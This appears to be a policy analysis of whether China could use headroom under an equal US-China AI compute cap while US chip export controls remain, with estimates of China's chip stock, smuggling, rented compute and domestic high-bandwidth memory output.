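# Could China Use Headroom Under a Compute Cap Without Relief from US Chip Export Controls?

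## What an equal ceiling with headroom is, and which US controls stand in its way

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the AI computing power a country may hold, measured as a stock of chips. People who draft international agreements on AI tend to start from computing power, or "compute", because governments can control it more easily than they can control data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Outsiders can detect serious AI work because it needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, whereas an algorithm is hard to withhold from anyone once it is out. Chips are easy to count, and very few companies can make the best ones.

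Some designs for a compute cap give the United States and China the same ceiling and set it above the compute China holds now. China's headroom is the gap between that ceiling and its stock of compute on the day the agreement starts. For the past four years, the United States has restricted the chips, parts and machines China would use to fill that gap, and a cap does not by itself lift any of those restrictions.

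### What gets counted

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend 950, is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. AI models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, so the die has thousands of small cores that multiply and add in parallel. The machines that print circuits can expose only a limited patch of silicon at a time, which limits the size of a die. Nvidia's dies had grown close to that limit by 2024, when the company turned to joining several dies in one accelerator, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Smaller dies also tend to have a higher yield, the share that work when they leave the factory.

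Stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit beside the logic die and connect to it through a very wide link. If data arrives from memory too slowly, even fast cores sit idle. This problem has grown. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. The package joins the die and memory on a shared base with very fine wiring, and making it is a difficult specialty of its own. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* names logic fabrication, memory fabrication and packaging as the bottlenecks on China's AI chips, and calls logic the most consequential.

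Accelerators differ so much in speed that simply counting them is a poor measure of computing power. At the pace just given, a chip three years newer is more than four times as fast. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak arithmetic speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design that can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A hundred thousand chips of half that speed count as 50,000 H100e. US export rules use a similar unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

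The H100e unit measures peak speed and leaves out memory. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100e despite its faster memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek judged Huawei's Ascend 910C to perform 60 percent as well as an H100, which may not match the ratio of the two chips' peak speeds. If Chinese chips do less work than their peak ratings suggest, China would use up an allowance counted in H100e faster than it gained useful compute.

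### Chips held, chips bought and single training runs

The phrase "compute cap" has no settled meaning. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses it for a ban on developing AI systems above a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) limits the scale of training to 10^24 operations, and *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on that agreement. The European Union's AI Act also has a threshold, at 10^25 operations, but crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

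A limit on the size of a training run does little to limit how many chips a country may own. A thousand H100s at peak performance would complete 10^24 operations in about twelve days, so a country with a million of them could do a thousand such runs at once without exceeding a limit of 10^24 operations per run. A cap on the stock of chips limits how fast a country can compute, but the country could still use all its chips on one run. It also doesn't limit total computing over time, since a country at its ceiling can do twice as much in two years as in one. For this reason, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) separates limits on operations over a period from limits on hardware capacity, and notes that researchers under a hardware limit could run their machines for longer.

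A limit on purchases restricts how much arrives each year but lets the total keep growing. The United States already applies one to H200-class chips licensed for China. The combined TPP of those exports may not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The nearest thing to a limit by country was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put strict caps on a middle tier of countries' access to advanced chips, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States wrote that rule alone, announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and has now rescinded most of it.

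An agreed ceiling on national compute stocks is less common than the term suggests. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Two of the eight include caps on chip production, but the paper has no category for a ceiling on what each country holds.

### Headroom in round numbers

Suppose China holds 1 million H100e and the United States 10 million. They sign a three-year agreement with an equal ceiling of 4 million. China's headroom is 3 million.

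Now suppose that China's factories turn out 400,000 H100e a year and China can buy nothing abroad. After three years it has added 1.2 million, and the agreement ends or comes up for review. Those 1.2 million are its reachable headroom, the part it could fill in time with the supply open to it. The other 1.8 million are nominal headroom: the treaty allows them, and no chips exist to fill them. In general:

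- headroom = ceiling − stock at the start
- reachable headroom = chips made + chips bought − chips retired over the term, up to the size of the headroom
- nominal headroom = headroom − reachable headroom

If 100,000 H100e wear out each year in the example, replacing them takes a quarter of China's output, and reachable headroom falls to 900,000 H100e.

The treaty sets the ceiling, but how much compute China can add under it depends mostly on factory output, foreign sellers and US policy. If the United States let China buy 600,000 H100e a year, and no chips wore out, those purchases would total 1.8 million over the treaty's term and use up the nominal headroom without any change to the treaty's text. Whether an equal ceiling gives China usable headroom while US controls stay in place therefore depends on how much compute China can produce itself.

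### The controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, administers four layers of controls. They close off different ways of getting compute: buying finished chips, assembling chips around foreign memory, building factories with foreign tools, and renting compute.

**Controls on finished accelerators** have stopped China from freely buying the fastest AI chips since October 2022. BIS announced them on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, and the part on chips took effect on 21 October. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, a requirement that BIS restated in May 2026, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The rules also restrict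 Chinese companies from getting round the controls by having their own designs made in factories abroad.

This layer has loosened somewhat. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences for chips of the H200 class. Since 15 January 2026 it has reviewed applications case by case, under conditions that Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* calls strict, including proof that US customers have enough supply. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change could narrow the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That ratio compares individual chips, not how many of them BIS will license or Beijing will let in.

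**High-bandwidth memory, from December 2024.** This control denies China the memory stacks that its own designers need to complete an accelerator. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), published on 2 December, applies it to foreign-made as well as American HBM, through a rule that claims US jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with US technology. The foreign reach is essential because two of the three producers that Koopmanschap and Barten list, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and only Micron is American. The control covers memory sold by itself, so a licensed H200 can enter China with HBM installed, but the same type of memory cannot be shipped there separately.

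**Chipmaking tools, from 2022 and in part earlier.** The tool controls deny China the machines it would need to make advanced chips in large numbers. The most important ones print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. China has never been able to buy them, because the first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to halt shipments years before BIS wrote its October 2022 rules. Those rules added licence requirements for any Chinese factory making advanced memory or logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better. BIS presumes it will refuse a licence if the factory's owner is Chinese. In December 2024 it added 24 more types of equipment to the controls. The controls hamper China's attempts to make HBM as well as logic dies, because HBM consists of stacked memory chips.

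How much the controls on chipmaking tools achieve is disputed. In the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP)'s *Moolenaar Urges US Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, committee chair John Moolenaar credits the EUV ban with leaving China unable to make chips below 7 nanometres at scale and at least seven years behind. He wants tighter controls, and complains in the same letter that a loophole still lets ASML ship to China. The committee's investigation, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, found that toolmakers had kept selling China vast quantities of highly capable equipment not classed as "advanced", including ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

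A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allies to stop much of that trade. It could cover both sales of older ASML machines and servicing of those already in China, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). In November 2026, the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). This layer could therefore tighten while an agreement is in force, which would shrink the headroom China can reach.

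**Remote use, from 19 November 2026.** The newest control denies Chinese companies large-scale rental of advanced US chips in foreign data centres. Until then, a company that could not legally buy a top Nvidia chip could rent time on one, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using third countries to get round the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. That is roughly 760 H100s, a small installation by current standards. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.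 The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts in many unlinked data centres. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may adjust it.

A treaty would have to settle whether rented chips count against the ceiling of the country where they are located or the country whose companies use them. The US rule goes by the user's headquarters. If a cap did the same, compute that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia would fill Chinese headroom, and the November rule would shrink the part of that headroom China can reach. If a cap went by location, chips rented abroad would not count against China's ceiling.

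### Where the ceiling sits

An equal ceiling also binds the United States, and how much the United States gives up depends on how high the ceiling is. The table uses the same invented figures as above (China starts with 1 million H100e, the United States with 10 million, and China can add 1.2 million in three years) and changes only the ceiling. It assumes that the United States either cuts to the ceiling at once or builds up to it by the end of the three years.

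| Equal ceiling | Effect on the US | China's headroom | Reachable | Nominal | US and China after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | cuts 8 million | 1 million | 1 million | none | 2 million and 2 million |
| 4 million | cuts 6 million | 3 million | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 4 million and 2.2 million |
| 10 million | freezes | 9 million | 1.2 million | 7.8 million | 10 million and 2.2 million |
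| 15 million | may add 5 million | 14 million | 1.2 million | 12.8 million | 15 million and 2.2 million |

Raising the ceiling from 4 million to 15 million makes the offer to China look nearly five times as generous but gives it no extra chips. The United States can use the increase because it can buy as many chips as it likes. Under a low ceiling, China fills all its headroom, but it draws level mainly because the United States has scrapped most of its stock or switched it off under inspection. Beijing could reasonably want a low ceiling even with every export control in place, because of the American cut rather than the headroom.

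The ten-to-one ratio in the example is realistic. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, from April 2026, puts the US advantage at roughly that, counting each country's processors weighted by their effectiveness. If the estimate is about right, any equal ceiling lower than ten times China's current stock would require the United States to give up chips. If the ceiling were high enough to avoid US cuts, China would have to increase its stock tenfold or more to fill it before the agreement expired.

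## How much AI compute China holds now

China had roughly 2 million H100 equivalents within its borders at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies rented perhaps another million abroad. American companies owned about 15 million. The Chinese figures are uncertain because smugglers brought in much of the stock and cloud companies don't disclose who rents their chips.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, is the fullest public count. It adds up the chips China gets by every route and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

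| Origin | H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

The top three rows, the chips physically in China, come to 1.8 million.

### Chips bought lawfully

Nvidia sold China a different set of chips each time the US tightened its export rules. Before October 2022, Chinese buyers took about 198,000 A100s, equivalent to 62,000 H100e. Over the next year they bought A800s and H800s, which were nearly as fast at arithmetic as the A100 and H100 but had slower links between chips. These added 155,000 H100e. China then bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington required a licence for them in April 2025. Each H20 has only 15 percent of an H100's speed, so together they count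 as 224,000 H100e. AMD supplied about another 22,000 H100e.

Nvidia and AMD's sales to China are the most certain part of the count. Both companies disclose a lot about these sales in their public filings, and from late 2022 Nvidia sold models designed only for the Chinese market. The A100 figure is less certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling start from court cases and journalism. For a 2025 paper, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gathered press reports of illegal sales, including an order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of around 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk started from that estimate and added a simulation for 2025.

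*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first starts from alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which total about 282,000 H100e. Most of that comes from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seem to hold far fewer chips than it imported. Epoch AI lowered the total to account for allegations that may prove false and raised it to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one moves, which gives a median of 700,000.

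Estimates of smuggled compute depend heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The two methods agree fairly well, but their ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

Customs data are also consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. For 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in *No Red Flags*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy around 600,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all earlier years. The customs category also covers ordinary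 servers, and Nanos and colleagues infer that the machines contain AI chips from their average price of $350,000 to $450,000. The price is persuasive evidence of the kind of goods traded but much weaker evidence of the quantity.

They also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s, or enough newer B200s to provide nearly 1.9 million H100e. If they are right, Epoch AI's median is already badly out of date.

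### Chinese-made chips

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestic total. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C, which together equal about 700,000 H100e. Nine smaller designers, led by Alibaba's chip arm T-Head, add about 200,000 H100e. T-Head has sold about 470,000 chips, but they are so slow that together they equal only 70,500 H100e.

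Company reports make the number of chips fairly certain, but the chips' real speed is less certain. China's 910Cs are worth 499,000 H100e if each has 77 percent of an H100's peak speed, which is ChinaTalk's figure, but 390,000 at the 60 percent that DeepSeek's researchers reported.

According to a reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article, a speech on a Chinese government website put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. If that total refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million inside China.

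### A check from the demand side

ChinaTalk's companion article, published a day later under the same title, also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do. That match is weaker support than it looks, because the estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how much of China's fleet is in use. The method starts with 237,000 H100e running around the clock to serve users, allows for idle time, and adds chips for training, which gives a minimum installed base of 558,000. It then divides by 20 percent, the share of the whole fleet it assumes is working at any moment.

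But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, so dividing it by 20 percent counts idleness twice. About 271,000 H100e are in use at a given moment, with training averaged over the year, and dividing that by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million. The 20 percent is a guess, and ChinaTalk's range is 10 to 30 percent.

### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk's figure for rented compute covers data centres that Chinese companies have built or leased abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. The largest uncertainty is a cluster that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The figure includes a multiplier to allow for unreported deals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper bound is close to half the world's stock, and is that high mostly because cloud companies disclose so little.

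This part of the stock may now be shrinking. Nanos and colleagues report that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants have been trying to sell their Nvidia chips since the remote-use rule of November 2026.

### The American stock

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 percent of that, at least 14 million, to the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses a wider count of US cloud providers and estimates 16 million. Google alone holds around 5 million, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

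These figures give the United States between seven and nine times China's 1.8 to 2 million. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) uses a ratio of nine to one, while *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins 2025) put it at more than ten to one. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. Epoch AI's first ownership estimate gave Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world total, which would make the ratio about fourteen to one, but it left out smuggled chips and those from Chinese designers other than Huawei.

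These estimates are all a year old, and the world's stock of AI compute grows to about two and a half times its size each year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. If the world stock had reached 32 million H100e by mid-2026, those shares would put about 3 million in China and 23 million in the United States. No one has published a breakdown by origin for 2026, so the figures below are for the end of 2025.

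### How counting rules change the headroom

If the US and China had agreed at the end of 2025 to cap their AI compute at 5 million H100e each, China's headroom would have depended heavily on what the treaty counted.

| What counts as China's | Stock | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Only chips needed for the work ChinaTalk estimates | 0.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Lawful imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.4 million | 3.6 million |
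| All chips in China | 1.8 million | 3.2 million |
| All chips in China, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 2.2 million |
| All chips in China, with H20s scored by memory bandwidth | 3.4 million | 1.6 million |

**Rented chips** would add about a million H100e to China's total if a treaty counted chips by user. Epoch AI's ownership data count them under the cloud companies that own them. If American companies own most of them, this change would lower the ratio of US to Chinese compute to about five to one. Counting by user would also make China's headroom unstable. If US rules ended the rentals after the treaty started, China's counted stock would fall by about a million H100e and its headroom would grow by the same amount, even though China had only lost compute.

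**Old chips** are still a small part of China's stock. Developers use a generation of chips to train leading models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Excluding everything China bought before October 2022 would reduce its stock by 63,000 H100e, or about 3 percent. Excluding the A800s and H800s as well would bring the total reduction to 217,000 H100e.

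**Idle chips** matter far more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mostly counts a chip once its maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on, and ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out. The first row of the table shows how far the stock falls if idle chips are exempt. That exemption would be easy to abuse, because a country could store working chips and plug them in later.

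Measuring chips by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed changes the estimate for Nvidia's H20 the most. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to satisfy US rules but gave it memory that delivers about 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100. Training depends mainly on arithmetic speed, but running a finished model for users often depends on memory bandwidth. China's 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed and nearly 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. The American total would rise much less under the bandwidth measure, since Nvidia made the H20 for China.

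The unit used to set a cap also affects how tightly it binds over time. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. A country that has reached a cap on arithmetic capacity could therefore keep adding useful capacity by replacing old chips with ones that have better memory.

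### Who gains from a false baseline

China would be most tempted to leave smuggled chips out of its declaration. Under a cap of 2 million H100e, which China could reach, 660,000 undeclared chips would give it a third more compute than the treaty allows. Under a cap of 10 million, hiding them would gain it little, because it could declare them all and still fall short of the cap. It might hide them anyway to protect the sellers and routes that still supply it.

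A treaty that set each country's allowance as a multiple of its declared stock would instead reward overstating that stock. Chinese companies already have reasons to misstate their figures in both directions. ChinaTalk suspects that AI labs understate the compute behind their models to look efficient and to avoid attention from US export officials, and it raises DeepSeek's published training figure by half to correct for this. Chip designers, particularly those preparing to sell shares, have reason to overstate shipments and peak speeds to impress investors.

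The US government would want a low count of American compute, so that less would have to be scrapped. It would also want rented chips counted by user, which would lower the American total and raise China's. American companies have their own interests too. According to Quartz, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, and a senior Commerce Department official contradicted him. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

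Taiwan packages nearly all advanced foreign chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so customs records offer an independent check on them. An inspector could compare the chips that left Taiwan with those the rest of the world can account for. Chips that China makes and installs at home never cross a border, so checking them would require access to factories or data centres.

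## High-bandwidth memory: the stockpile, domestic output and smuggling

Chinese-designed chips supply about half of the compute inside China, but many of them use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C, the company's best chip of 2025, found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's production. Chinese firms bought most of that memory in 2024, before the US ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share by the end of 2026. A compute cap in 2027 would therefore begin just as China came to depend on its own memory factories and on smuggling.

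### Making a stack

An HBM stack is made from dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The maker prints memory circuits on a wafer, etches thousands of holes through each die and fills them with copper. These connections, called through-silicon vias, carry power and data vertically through the finished stack. The maker then grinds the wafer down to a few tens of microns and cuts it into dies. Finally, it stacks eight or twelve dies on a base die, which links the stack to the accelerator, and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps.

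US controls cover some of these steps much better than others. The table follows Epoch AI's list of tools, except for the bonding row, which comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Step | What the tools do | Do US controls cover the tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Via etching | Cut deep holes through the silicon | Partly: Lam Research's (US) but not Tokyo Electron's (Japan) |
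| Via filling | Line the holes and fill them with copper | Yes |
| Thinning | Grind the wafer down | Only in limited ways |
| Dicing | Cut the wafer into dies | No |
| Bonding | Stack the dies and join them | The newest machines, but not all older ones |
| Inspection | Find misaligned or damaged layers | No |

Patel and colleagues doubt that the limits on bonding machines matter much, because a factory can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. They think via formation is the critical step and note that China can still buy leading equipment for it from Japanese suppliers. They also say that CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest memory maker, bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it, though Washington ultimately did not.

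### Why losses multiply

One bad die can ruin a whole stack. If a maker stacked its dies without testing them, the share of working stacks would be *d*ⁿ × *b*ⁿ, where *d* is the share of dies that work, *b* is the share of bonding steps that succeed and *n* is the number of layers. If 70 percent of dies worked and every bond succeeded, 49 percent of two-layer stacks would work, but only 6 percent of eight-layer stacks would.

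Makers avoid most of this loss by testing the dies first and throwing away the bad ones. Die failures then count only once, but bonding failures still multiply with every layer:

- overall yield = *d* × *b*ⁿ
- stacks per wafer = (dies per wafer ÷ *n*) × overall yield

A wafer with room for 400 memory dies, an illustrative round number, would give 50 stacks of eight if every die and bond worked. If only 30 percent of the dies work, the remaining 120 are enough for 15 stacks. If each bonding step also succeeds 95.6 percent of the time, 70 percent of those stacks survive, and the wafer gives 10 or 11.

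The 30 and 70 percent estimates for CXMT come from HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). The site is a small Hungarian hardware outlet and doesn't explain where the split comes from, but the product of the two figures, 21 percent, agrees with better-sourced reports of CXMT's overall yield. The same article gives a figure of about 3,000 vias per layer.

Taller stacks hold more memory, but more of them fail during bonding. At the same bonding success rate, only 58 percent of twelve-layer stacks would survive, and the wafer would yield about a sixth less memory than with eight-layer stacks. Epoch AI thinks CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

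### The foreign stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in December 2024, after the US announced the ban but before it required full compliance. Officials and the press had been signalling the ban for months. Samsung also had few other buyers, because it had failed to enter the supply chain for Western accelerators.

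Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which carry eight each. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. It estimates that Huawei needed about 7.6 million of these to make about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, assuming a fifth of the memory was lost in faulty packages. At the same loss rate, the remaining 2.8 million would complete 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it believes Huawei used smuggled memory in place of part of the stockpile in 2025. It expects Huawei to finish all 430,000 in 2026.

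Exactly when China will run short of foreign HBM is uncertain. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected it to happen by the end of that year, while Epoch AI's estimate is about a year later. If Epoch AI's 80 percent figure is right, other Chinese designers received 2.6 million stacks, some of which may last into 2027. Even so, the stockpile can add little to the headroom China could use under a cap that has not yet begun.

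The remaining stockpile is also old. Most of it is 16-gigabyte (GB) stacks of HBM2E, which is two generations behind the HBM3E in current Nvidia chips. Huawei's newest chip that uses HBM needs faster stacks of at least 24 GB, so Huawei can use the old stacks only in an older accelerator.

The episode also matters for the design of a cap. A treaty that counted only finished accelerators would not cover stockpiled memory, so a country at its ceiling could keep buying memory stacks and logic dies and assemble them quickly if the agreement collapsed.

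### What CXMT and XMC can make

CXMT moved from trial runs to production during 2026. HardverFokusz.hu dates CXMT's first trial production of HBM3E to August. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that the company was making small quantities. In late October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and would begin limited production within two months (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Morgan Stanley's analysts now believe mass production began in November.

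Epoch AI bases its estimates of future output on SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will start 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. These year-end rates overstate the average for each year, so Epoch AI adjusts for that. It also assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Together, the two adjustments cut its estimate of how many accelerators Huawei will make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three-quarters.

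The next table applies the same adjustments to CXMT's wafers, assuming that capacity grows linearly between year ends. The stack counts use the example above, with 400 dies per wafer and eight layers per stack.

| Year | Wafer starts a month at year end | Wafers that reach finished chips in the year | Stacks at 25% overall yield | Stacks at 40% | Stacks at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 110,000 | 1.4 million | 2.2 million | 3.3 million |
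| 2027 | 55,000 | 385,000 | 4.8 million | 7.7 million | 11.6 million |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 725,000 | 9.1 million | 14.5 million | 21.8 million |

Epoch AI's own estimate for 2026 is consistent with the lowest yield in the table. Epoch AI projects that China will make enough HBM for 240,000 of Huawei's newest chips, which use four stacks each. With allowances for other customers and packaging losses, this implies ten to thirteen working stacks per wafer, or 20 to 25 percent of the maximum.

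XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, adds little in this forecast. Epoch AI assumes that it makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, but no published production figure supports that ratio. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent by 2028, as rival designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba take more.

### How good CXMT's yield is

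Yield affects the 2027 figure as much as new factories do, and published estimates of it differ. In October, Reuters' sources put it at 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. On 3 December, Nomura put the yield after final testing at about 25 percent. On 5 December, Morgan Stanley estimated a yield of about 40 percent, with a target of 50 to 70 percent by the second quarter of 2027. *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) gives both banks' figures.

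The estimates may cover different production steps. If Morgan Stanley's 40 percent covers only the dies, and 70 percent of stacks survive bonding, the overall yield would be 28 percent, close to Nomura's figure and within Reuters' range. It is unclear from press accounts which steps the Morgan Stanley figure includes. A jump from 25 to 40 percent in about a month is possible early in production, when engineers are still finding large faults, but a difference in definition seems at least as likely.

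CXMT's expected climb to a yield of 50 percent or more by mid-2027 is ambitious. 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, cites an earlier report that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of 10 to 20 percent when they began making HBM3E in 2024. The industry now estimates their yields at about 70 percent. CXMT may have started from a better position, but its rivals have had about two years to improve, while CXMT would have six months. It would also be expanding several times over, and so continually bringing new machines and staff up to standard.

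CXMT's working stacks may also be slower than their HBM3E label suggests. One of Reuters' sources said that they performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. Huawei's newest chip with HBM is meant to get 4 terabytes a second (TB/s) from four stacks, or 1 TB/s from each. At the standard HBM3 speed of about 0.8 TB/s a stack, it would get about 3.3 TB/s, which is still roughly as much as an H100 gets.

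### Wafers are not the limit

CXMT has plenty of DRAM capacity. Nomura expects it to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 280,000 a year earlier, with a target of about 600,000 in 2030. The 30,000 wafers that SemiAnalysis forecasts for HBM are less than 9 percent of the 2026 figure. Patel and colleagues calculate that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its wafer capacity, if it had the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines.

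That equipment is arriving slowly. CXMT's new 17.1 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging HBM has slipped from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year, according to *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026). In July, *記憶體三大原廠鬆口氣？* (TechNews, 2026) cited a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo that CXMT's filing for its stock-market listing included no investment in HBM equipment. The company may be paying for HBM from other funds or through its packaging subsidiaries.

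CXMT has good commercial reasons to keep making mainly ordinary DRAM. Morgan Stanley estimates that world supply of DRAM will fall short of demand by 17 percent in 2026 and 15 percent in 2027, so ordinary memory sells at high prices. *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (Chen, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times its level a year earlier, and that its share of global DRAM revenue reached 9 percent. CXMT gives up that revenue on each wafer it moves to HBM, and at a 25 percent yield most of the silicon is scrapped. Beijing could order or subsidise the switch, but SemiAnalysis forecasts that the HBM share will rise to 20 percent by 2028, which suggests a gradual shift rather than an emergency programme.

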